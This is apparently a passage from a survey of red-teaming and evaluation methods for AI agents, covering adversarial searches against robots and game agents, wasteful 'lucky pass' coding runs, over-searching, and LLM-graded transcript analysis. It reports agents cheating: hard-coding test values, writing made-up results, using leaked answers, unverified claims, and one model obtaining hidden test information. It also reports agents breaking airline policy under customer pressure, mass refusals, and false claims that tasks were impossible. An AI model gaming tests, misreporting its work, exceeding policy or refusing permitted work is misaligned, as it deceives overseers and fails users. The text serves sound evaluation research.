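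### Changing the environment instead of the opponent

Most policies have no opponent, but a searcher can change their environment instead. Ruderman and colleagues found simple mazes that defeated strong navigation agents. The same mazes also defeated other agents, including some with very different networks, so several systems shared the weakness, as in Go.

Uesato and colleagues, who used earlier failures to find the humanoid's falls, also tested a simulated racing car. They searched for track shapes on which the car would crash into a wall. Testing random tracks took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the guided search took 5.

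Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for deaths in the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program tried sequences of actions until Mario completed a level, backtracking whenever he died. The places where it had to backtrack are dangerous, but an agent can survive them, since the search eventually found a way past. The researchers then put trained agents in these places and let them play for 40 steps, ten times each.

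An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10% of the tests, while the agent with the largest choice of moves died in about 38%. Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between deaths and reward was −0.7, so agents with higher rewards usually died less. But among the agents with little training, the one that died least also earned the lowest reward. Some of the deaths in the 38% may never matter in normal play, because the test places come from the search program's route, which the agent might not take.

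### Red-teaming robots

In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained a second agent to make a simulated robot fail at tasks such as stacking and pushing. This agent chooses among 20 changes to the scene, such as making the cube red or the table green. It earns a reward of 1,000 if the robot fails and a small penalty if the robot succeeds, so it learns to choose the changes that cause failures.

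Sagar and Senanayake treat the probability that this agent chooses a change as the probability of failure under that change. But the agent's probabilities have to add up to 1, so they rank a robot's weaknesses without giving its failure rates. A robot that failed under all 20 changes would get about 5% for each, while a far better robot that failed under only one could get nearly 100% for that change. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low number doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of failure.

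Entropy measures how evenly each robot policy's probabilities are spread, and an even spread over 20 changes would give about 3.0. One policy scored 2.79 and another 2.11, so the second policy's failures were concentrated in fewer kinds of scene.

Newer work searches much larger spaces. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for scenes in which a robot often fails its task. They vary 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, as well as colors and reflections. To avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly, they sort scenes by the policy's internal features at the start of the run and keep the worst scenes of each kind.

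The search could easily produce an unfair test. For example, the instruction to pick up the bowl next to the plate becomes wrong if the search moves the bowl across the table. A repair program moves the objects back just far enough to make the instruction correct again. Zhao and colleagues also run the robot four times in each scene and give the scene a score of zero if all four runs fail, since the task may be impossible there.

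With only four runs per scene, this rule discards some of the worst weaknesses. If the robot fails 90% of the time in a scene, all four runs will fail about 66% of the time, and the search will treat the scene as harmless. A scene with a true failure rate of 25% has about a 5% chance of producing three failures in four runs, which makes it look much worse than it is. Because the search tries many scenes and favors the worst results, it will select scenes that failed this often by chance. New runs in the chosen scenes would give a fairer estimate of their failure rates.

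*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits real camera images, for example by adding a trash can to the scene, to predict failures without running the robot.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for unsafe behavior instead of failed tasks. It adds one object to a simulated scene where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth in ordinary runs. If nothing unsafe happens, the search moves the object closer to the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. Written rules define a violation as an instantaneous event, a repeated event, or two events in a certain order.

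The search triggered the chosen violation in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on which of six robot policies it tested. Instant violations were the easiest to trigger, with an average rate of over 95%, compared with 88.9% for repeated events and 66.1% for ordered ones. The weakest policy, OpenVLA, had the lowest overall rate. Zhang and colleagues think it had fewer ordered violations partly because it was worse at the tasks, so a low rate doesn't always mean a robot is safer.

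### Failures that a search can score

In most of the unsafe runs, the robot completed its task or at least handled the right objects. A success rate would have counted the completed runs as good. Zhang and colleagues found the unsafe runs because they had written rules for damage and danger.

Without such a rule, a search finds losses and crashes much more easily than waste. An opponent trained only to beat Leela gets no reward when Leela wastes moves in a game Leela still wins. A searcher could instead use tablebases to count wasted moves and look for the endgame positions where Leela wastes the most, but would already have to know that wasted moves are a problem. Automated auditors of language models also need some way to judge whether an answer is bad.

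### Existence and prevalence

Zhang and colleagues' 95.5% success rate applies to scenes where the search has already moved a hazard toward the robot's gripper. Like any search's success rate, it doesn't measure how often failures would happen in ordinary use, such as accidents in a kitchen.

Uesato and colleagues could estimate that kind of chance because they knew how often each starting condition would normally occur. Suppose 1% of racetracks are difficult, and a car crashes on 10% of those and never on the others. Its true crash rate is 0.1%. If a search picks difficult tracks half the time, the car will crash in 5% of runs. Difficult tracks are 50 times as common in the search as in normal use, so each crash should count as one fiftieth of a crash, which gives 5%/50, or 0.1%.

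The correction requires a known distribution of normal situations. A simulator has one, but nobody knows in advance how often a robot's future owners will move a lamp or leave a cup in the way. Failure rates matter most when failures are severe. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. If a search finds a crash, the carmaker still doesn't know whether the car will crash once in a million miles or once in a billion.

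In Go, how often the ring appears depends on what opponents know. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they did. For an ordinary player, the risk was tiny. Once the attack was public, anyone who learned it could create the ring on purpose, so its earlier frequency was no longer a good measure of the risk.

### Are the situations unnatural?

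Wang and colleagues' adversary only places stones or passes, like any other player. They criticize another attack on KataGo for adding two moves to the game, because an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves has much easier ways to win. One could still object that no sensible opponent plays like their adversary, so the losses are weak evidence about KataGo's skill. This objection would be stronger if the attacker could change the board at will, but it is partly fair for the first adversary, which won through early passes and a technical scoring rule.

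Human replication answers the objection better than the adversary's win rate does, because Pelrine could not have adapted the attack to new games and other programs if it had depended on an exact sequence of strange moves. The attack also transferred to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness isn't specific to one network.

*Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine had varying success with the later attacks. The larger ring attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts. The ring attack that the researchers had first trained against that version failed more than 20 times before it worked at 512 visits. Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo at a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. The adversary trained to use the gift attack still won 91% of its games at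 512 visits, so the weakness is real, but human players may rarely be able to exploit it.

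## Coding and search agents that reach the right answer wastefully

Developers usually judge a coding agent by whether its finished code passes tests. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a bug report from a real software project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between runs that pass these tests. They collected 2,614 runs on 60 tasks from eight language models, all using the same agent software. For 47 of the tasks, they had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference of known-good solutions. They judged that 122 of the 1,136 passing runs on these 47 tasks (10.7%) reached a passing result through a weak process, which they call a Lucky Pass.

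### Labeling the steps

The AgentLens software first labels each step by its purpose. Exploration is reading files and searching, implementation is editing source code, verification is testing or rechecking an edit, and orchestration is planning and bookkeeping.

The tool an agent uses often doesn't show the purpose of a step. Agents do much of their work through terminal commands, and giving these all the same label would put 70% to 80% of steps in one category. AgentLens therefore labels steps using fixed rules that depend on earlier steps. For example, opening a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file.

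To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 steps. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules gave the same label for 93.8% of those. Most disagreements were about reading a file after an edit. The agreement supports the labels of individual steps, but not the judgment that a whole run was weak.

### Merging passing runs into a reference

AgentLens next merges passing runs of the same task into a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they differ. Suppose one agent searches for a function, opens file A, edits it and runs the tests, while another takes the same first two steps but then edits file B. The merged tree has two shared steps followed by two branches. A new run can follow either branch, but if it opens an unrelated file instead, AgentLens records where it left the tree.

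Agents rarely take exactly the same step, so AgentLens treats some steps as equivalent. For instance, two steps match if they concern the same function or if the lines they read or edit overlap by at least 30%. The tree used to score a run never includes that run.

The approach resembles process mining, which reconstructs how work is done from event logs. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies one branch of process mining, conformance checking, to language-model agents by comparing their logs with a prescribed workflow. In its example, an agent answers a question about code correctly twice, but the second time it doesn't look anything up. A written rule requiring a lookup would catch this. AgentLens doesn't need such a rule, but it needs several successful runs of the same task.

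*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also learns from good runs, but builds a more compact model based on which actions directly follow each other. A model that records only these pairs can miss loops. If one good run goes from reading to testing and another goes from testing to reading, the model will accept an agent that alternates between reading and testing forever. A tree keeps the full order of each run, so its paths end.

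### Two scores for the same run

AgentLens computes two scores from 0 to 100. The pass/fail score tests whether the process is related to the outcome, and the quality score sorts runs into tiers. Both include coherence, which measures whether the agent moves forward through the stages:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

A move from exploration to implementation is forward, and a move from verification back to exploration is backward. Moves within a stage count only toward the total. In a blind retry, the agent repeats a similar action without working out why the last attempt failed.

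Suppose an agent reads, edits, tests and returns to reading three times. It makes 6 forward moves, 3 backward moves and 3 moves within a stage, and 3 of the 12 moves are blind retries. Its coherence is 6/9 × (1 − 3/12) = 0.50. Sahoo and colleagues give about 0.51 for a run with three such returns and a cluster of blind retries.

The table works out both scores for this run. The values other than coherence are invented, and the weights are those of AgentLens.

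| Component | Value | Weight in pass/fail score | Weight in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the closest path, partly by order | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of the whole tree covered | 15 | 0.15 | none |
| Share of the closest path covered | 25 | none | 0.25 |
| Coherence | 50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Timing of the stages | 80 | 0.35 | none |
| Share of the reference's stages matched | 50 | none | 0.18 |
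| Similarity in the sequence of stages | 40 | none | 0.12 |
| Outcome (100 for a pass, 0 for a fail) | 100 | none | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **51.3** | **45.6** |

The pass/fail score had an AUROC of 0.766. Comparing each run with its most similar passing run did slightly better, at 0.805, but it doesn't show where a run left the known paths.

A passing run is Ideal if its quality score is at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Of the passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal and 69.1% were Solid. The invented run is Lucky, even though its pass/fail score is above 46.4, the cutoff at which a run looks more like a pass than a failure.

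The researchers rounded that cutoff up to 47 and used it as the Lucky boundary on the quality score. But the quality score has different components and adds 10 points to every passing run, so 47 has no special meaning on that scale. Another reasonable boundary would have given a different share of Lucky Passes.

### Five kinds of weak pass

AgentLens checks for five types of waste: regression loops, blind retries, redundant steps, unnecessary exploration, and cyclic patterns. It uses these and other signals to sort the Lucky Passes into five categories. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, so the number of tokens indicates how much computation a run uses.

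| Category | Runs | Average steps | Average wasted steps | Average tokens | Runs with some verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0 | 34,000 | 0% |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 857,000 | 60% |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 162,000 | 56% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1,377,000 | 80% |
| Different but valid approach | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 233,000 | 87% |

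In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 had to make a one-line fix in the web framework Django. It made the edit on step 6 and ran the relevant tests successfully on step 43. It then took 57 more steps, repeatedly reading the same directories, and used 2.6 million tokens in total.

The waste detector missed most of this waste. It counted an average of 3.2 wasted steps per run across five runs, or 16 in total, but the Django run alone had 57 steps after the tests had passed.

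### Is a weak pass a wasteful one?

Going by the percentages in *AGENTLENS*, about 54 of the 122 Lucky Passes had no detected waste. An appendix table shows that loops and redundant steps were more common in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones. One likely reason is that many Lucky Passes were very short, and a three-step run has little room for a loop. Blind retries differed in size, wasting an average of 11.4 steps each in Lucky runs and 2.7 in Ideal ones.

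Like an anomaly detector, AgentLens misses waste that appears in its reference. For 30 of the 47 tasks, the passing runs available for the reference included at least one Lucky Pass. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without Lucky Passes, the share of runs rated Lucky rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. These figures aren't comparable with 10.7% because the rebuilt trees differ from the original ones. Excluding Lucky Passes removes only the worst examples, so milder waste remains in the reference.

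Scoring can also make the opposite error and penalize a good solution because it is unusual. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, and checked the fix, but scored only 37 because its approach overlapped little with the tree. The researchers call such runs "Divergent-but-Valid" and consider them the least concerning. Excluding them lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

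The label "incomplete implementation" is uncertain too. AgentLens assigns every category automatically, and it labels a fix incomplete based on its small overlap with the reference. A person would have to examine the code to confirm that something is missing.

Some of the runs counted as passes may not have solved their tasks. On a task from the Python library Requests, GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching. Neither edited the source code, yet both runs count as passes. Either the tests didn't detect the bug or the recorded results are wrong. This task produced 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other.

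Sahoo and colleagues also list missing verification as a reason for the low rating in 94.3% of the 122 Lucky Passes. But their counts by category show that the agent did some verification in 65 of them, so "missing" often seems to mean that there was less verification than in the reference.

### Differences between models

The Lucky rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The table's last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, includes only the two categories that involve repeated attempts or excessive exploration.

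| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky | Brute force or excessive exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% | 2.7% |
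| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% | 20.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 have similar Lucky rates but nearly opposite behavior. About half of Opus 4.6's Lucky Passes were untested quick fixes, while GPT-4.1 mostly retried or explored for too long. Across all models, the two wasteful categories make up only 4.1% of passing runs.

Ranking the eight models by quality instead of pass rate changes every model's position, though three move by only one place. GPT-4o rises from last to third. The quality ranking covers only passing runs, so GPT-4o might have benefited from solving mainly easy tasks, but the order was the same on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once.

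### Search agents that keep searching

Search agents answer difficult questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared six of them on 830 questions. All six searched the same collection of about 100,000 documents, and people had marked which ones contained evidence for each question. The researchers could therefore check whether a search had found anything new without asking a language model to judge.

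In this analysis, an episode is one search plus any documents the agent opens before the next search. If an agent makes 20 searches and finds new evidence only in the second, fourth and sixth, three of its episodes are productive and the last 14 form an unproductive tail.

Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. Most of these found no evidence, and the rest found only documents the agent had already seen. The median tail ranged from 1 episode for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. GLM 5.1 was also the most accurate agent, with 74.1% correct answers and a median of 14 searches. The least accurate was gpt-oss-120b, with 38.0% correct answers and a median of 33 searches.

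Counting repeated queries would miss nearly all of this waste. Even gpt-oss-120b sent nearly the same query twice in a row only 5.0% of the time, and the other agents did so at most 1.5%. The agents usually reworded the query or tried a new angle and still found nothing.

The tails were 3.0 to 6.1 times as long in runs that ended with a wrong answer. In about half to two-thirds of those runs, the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. Liu and colleagues call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since an agent without the answer has a reason to keep looking. Long tails are therefore more a sign of failure than a hidden flaw in successful runs, although successful agents also made some unproductive searches.

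The measure also relies on hindsight. On a question about a state bird, Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another and reached the correct answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird, after 37 searches. Searches that ruled out other states helped, even if they returned none of the marked documents. Late searches can also lead to correct answers. The researchers estimate that stopping every agent after 20 episodes would preserve at most 86% to 92% of its correct answers.

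### Does rewarding only the answer cause over-searching?

Developers often train search agents with a reward for the correct answer and no penalty for searching. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent during such training. By step 50, the agent searched on almost every question, even when it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches that came after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%.

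In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared different rewards on the same starting model. Their method uses a language model to work backward from the answer and mark the steps that supplied evidence for it. A step doesn't count if a later one supplied the same evidence better. They then trained a smaller model to do this marking and rewarded correct runs in which a high share of the steps were useful. They tested the resulting agents on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and HLE-Verified, a set of difficult questions from many fields.

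| Training reward | BrowseComp accuracy | Turns | HLE-Verified accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.6% | 11.5 | 17.1% | 4.4 |
| Correct answer only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| Correct answer with fewer tool calls | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| Correct answer with more useful steps | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

Rewarding only the answer more than doubled turns but also roughly doubled accuracy, so a good deal of the extra searching was probably useful. Rewarding useful steps then cut turns by 15.1% and 33.2% with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that at least that much of the work was unnecessary. Rewarding fewer calls removed more turns but lowered BrowseComp accuracy by almost 7 points. In Tang and colleagues' work, a fixed penalty for searching also lowered accuracy, and it made training collapse around step 250.

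Tang and colleagues then based the penalty on what each question required. If the agent can answer without searching, every search is penalized. Otherwise, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest used in any correct run. If three correct runs used two, three and five searches, the run with five is penalized for three. This method has the same limitation as AgentLens's tree, because any wasted searches in the shortest correct run are treated as necessary.

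Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a small search agent rewarded only for correctness spammed searches without becoming more accurate. Verma blames the missing efficiency reward but gives no search counts. That run also lacked rewards for other behaviors, such as basing the answer on retrieved text. Verma paused, at about step 250, the run that removed only the search penalty, so the effect of that penalty alone remains unknown.

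Developers can also discover over-searching during training. In *SearchArt* (2026), a team at Huawei Cloud used automated analysis to compare tool use in successful, failed and overlong runs. Many of the overlong runs came from repetitive searches that found little, not from faults in the search tools. The team then penalized redundant and unproductive tool use.

Rewarding only the answer can lead agents to search too little as well as too much. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found some agents that sent duplicate queries and others that answered from memory when they needed to search. Some developers encourage more searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, provided the answer earns some credit. For a fully correct answer, worth 0.9, the bonus is 0.0225 after 5 calls and 0.135 after 30. A separate penalty discourages repetition, but an agent that already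 has the answer after 5 calls can still earn more by continuing to search.

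## Reading benchmark transcripts to see how agents earned their scores

AgentLens labels an agent's steps with fixed rules, but such rules can't easily detect a guessed answer or a customer refund that violates company policy. Detecting these requires reading what the agent wrote. A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, so researchers increasingly use language models for the first reading and then check a sample by hand.

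### From a question to flagged passages

Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, uses language models to summarize transcripts, search them for a behavior and group similar results. A researcher uploads the transcripts and asks a question in plain language, such as whether the agent cheated. A language model reads each transcript, flags the ones that seem to match and explains why, citing the relevant passages.

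The original question is usually too vague. Researchers read some of the results, see what the model misinterpreted, and rewrite the question as a rubric, which is a written procedure for deciding each case. The language model that applies the rubric is called a grader.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which a customer persuaded an airline's service agent to break company policy. Under their rubric, the grader identifies the policy that applies, checks whether the customer pressed for something it forbids, and then checks whether the agent gave in. The rubric excludes runs in which the agent cancels the wrong booking by mistake or breaks the policy before the customer has applied any pressure.

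Finally, people label a sample of transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the grader's.

### Behind the scores on four benchmarks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on nine models on nine benchmarks of web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the grader, on 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

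In AssistantBench, agents answer questions by browsing the web. The researchers found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) shows one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the dataset's page after it turned up in a web search. In two of the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without using the answer, so not all eight inflated a score.

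CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a published paper's results by running its code. One agent guessed the results from prior knowledge instead, and another, based on DeepSeek V3, ran into errors and wrote made-up values into a file. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents hard-coded values to pass the tests. Kapoor and colleagues give examples but no count, so it is unclear how much the shortcuts raised the scores.

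Agents made costly mistakes on the airline benchmark, tau-Bench. One agent refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Under pass/fail scoring, an overcharge counts the same as any other failure, including one in which the agent does nothing.

These examples come from an agent that the researchers later excluded because its prompt contained examples from the test. They found the leak through the same transcript analysis, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. These examples show what kinds of mistakes agents make, but not how often a properly tested agent would make them.

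Kapoor and colleagues report how often agents violated an instruction in 1,634 transcripts from the other three benchmarks. The definition of a violation differed by benchmark, so the rates are not comparable between rows.

| Benchmark | What counted as a violation | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Claiming something the agent had not looked up | 67.0% | 44.7% |
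| CORE-Bench | Wrong field names or data types in the results file | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| SciCode | Final answer is not valid Python code | 10.5% | 0% |

The 44.7% for AssistantBench is the most revealing figure because it concerns answers that scored well. In one example, an agent found the closest bar and said it was wheelchair accessible without checking a source. An answer like that can be correct by luck, and it then scores the same as one the agent verified.

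People read 49 of the flagged AssistantBench runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. If the flags are equally precise for successful runs, at least 39% of those runs contained a real violation. Similar checks found a precision of 94% for a rubric on tau-Bench (36 runs) and 100% for one on CORE-Bench (31 runs). None of the three checks covered the rubric for cheating.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure recall, so the eight cases of leaked answers are a minimum. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 apply the AssistantBench rubric. Its agreement with GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the rubric is clear enough for two models to apply it similarly, but both could make the same mistakes.

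### An airline benchmark with faulty tasks

In tau-Bench's airline test, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. Results are often given as pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of only 0.8^5, or about 33%.

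Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on the test's 50 tasks. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest that the task itself is flawed. They gave graders in Docent the full transcript, the policy and the answer key, and then checked each task by hand.

They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price.

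Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure understated consistent success by nearly half. Almost the whole increase comes from removing tasks that agents hardly ever passed five times in a row, since the two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks might have been difficult even without the faults. Repairing them and rerunning the agents would give a better estimate of how much the faults lowered the agents' scores.

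The score also didn't show which agents customers could talk into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for an exception. Kirgis and colleagues had a grader count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

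An airline would care about this difference because real customers quickly learn what works. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only thirteen tasks and the researchers don't report how well the grader's labels for persuasion matched human labels.

### Refusals that look like failures

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed, and that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport their progress or do something disruptive.

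The transcripts came from nine models, 71 tasks and ten attempts at each. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything odd. Then they counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases, and had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for particular statements.

Counting messages was enough to reveal the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted these refusals as answers, using a submission tool that it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these runs as failures, although they don't show whether the model had the skill to solve the tasks.

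Other models gave up. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20% to 60% of the messages from three models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The models tended to write long farewell messages as they stopped using their tools.

GPT-4.1 was more reliable when reading one message at a time than a whole transcript. Checking 90 long transcripts for a single statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would cost up to about £2,100. AISI validated these results only with spot checks and recommends proper statistical validation.

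### A capability estimate that depends on cheating

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had the opposite problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, 2026).

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

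| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the scoring of cheating runs matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If those runs are left out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is right at 16 hours.

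Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is probably too strict in some cases. Excluding the cheating runs assumes the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on those it can't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

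Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the model's cheating rate.

In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower detected rate can mean less cheating or better-hidden cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and warned that if later models visibly misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

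### How far to trust a grader

Kirgis and colleagues compared several ways of finding the faulty airline tasks and treated their own manual review as correct. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks independently.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The graders missed very few faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks along with 23 faulty ones. If only 5 of the 50 tasks had been faulty, the same error rates would have given GPT-5 a precision of about 18%. The two human teams disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks, so the manual review is an uncertain standard.

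Graders do better when the behavior is easier to recognize. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a procedure for building and checking a grader, with refusals on cybersecurity tasks as their example:

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether their test results were valid.
2. Collect the transcripts in a searchable database and remove incomplete runs.
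3. Read some of them. Scores were unexpectedly low, and in several transcripts the agent declined to take important steps.
4. Narrow the question to something visible in a transcript, such as whether refusals caused the failures.
5. Build the grader. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so the researchers had a language model sort runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
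6. Validate the grader against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the tasks that a model refused.

In the sixth step, the grader had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 at detecting whether a refusal occurred. The researchers then noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the rubric and compared the grader's labels with the same human labels again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of transcripts for the final check, because a rubric adjusted to fit one set tends to look better on that set than on new ones.

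Dubois and colleagues also list common grader errors. A grader may start doing the agent's task instead of judging it, report something that isn't in the transcript, or overlook something in the middle of a long one. Some graders favor longer answers or answers from models similar to themselves. Requiring the grader to cite the passage it relies on reduces false reports and lets a person check each report quickly. Citations don't help with missed cases, so people also need to read some transcripts that the grader didn't flag.

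How much validation is necessary depends on the claim. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. Kirgis and colleagues advise designing a search for such incidents to miss as few as possible, because people can easily discard false alarms.

Estimating a behavior's prevalence from a grader's flags requires knowing both the grader's precision and its recall. Suppose a grader flags 40 of 1,000 runs and people confirm 30. They then read 100 of the 960 unflagged runs and find 2 more cases, which suggests that the grader missed about 19 and that the prevalence is about 4.9%. But with only 2 cases in the sample, the grader could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to 68, so the prevalence could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, even after people have read 140 transcripts.

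Kirgis and colleagues also recommend computing prevalence separately for successful and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating hardly inflates the score.

### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Developers often need transcripts to find the faults in a benchmark, though Kirgis and colleagues accept that a properly built one would, in theory, make reading them for this purpose unnecessary. The leaked examples in tau-Bench were in the benchmark's official code, and Kapoor and colleagues noticed them only when they analyzed the runs. Experienced evaluators make mistakes too. A scoring bug in one of METR's own test suites had lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

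A newer version of tau-Bench fixes several known problems, but a repaired benchmark still needs checking when new models are evaluated on it. Nobody can anticipate every shortcut, especially in long tasks that give an agent many ways to reach a passing result.

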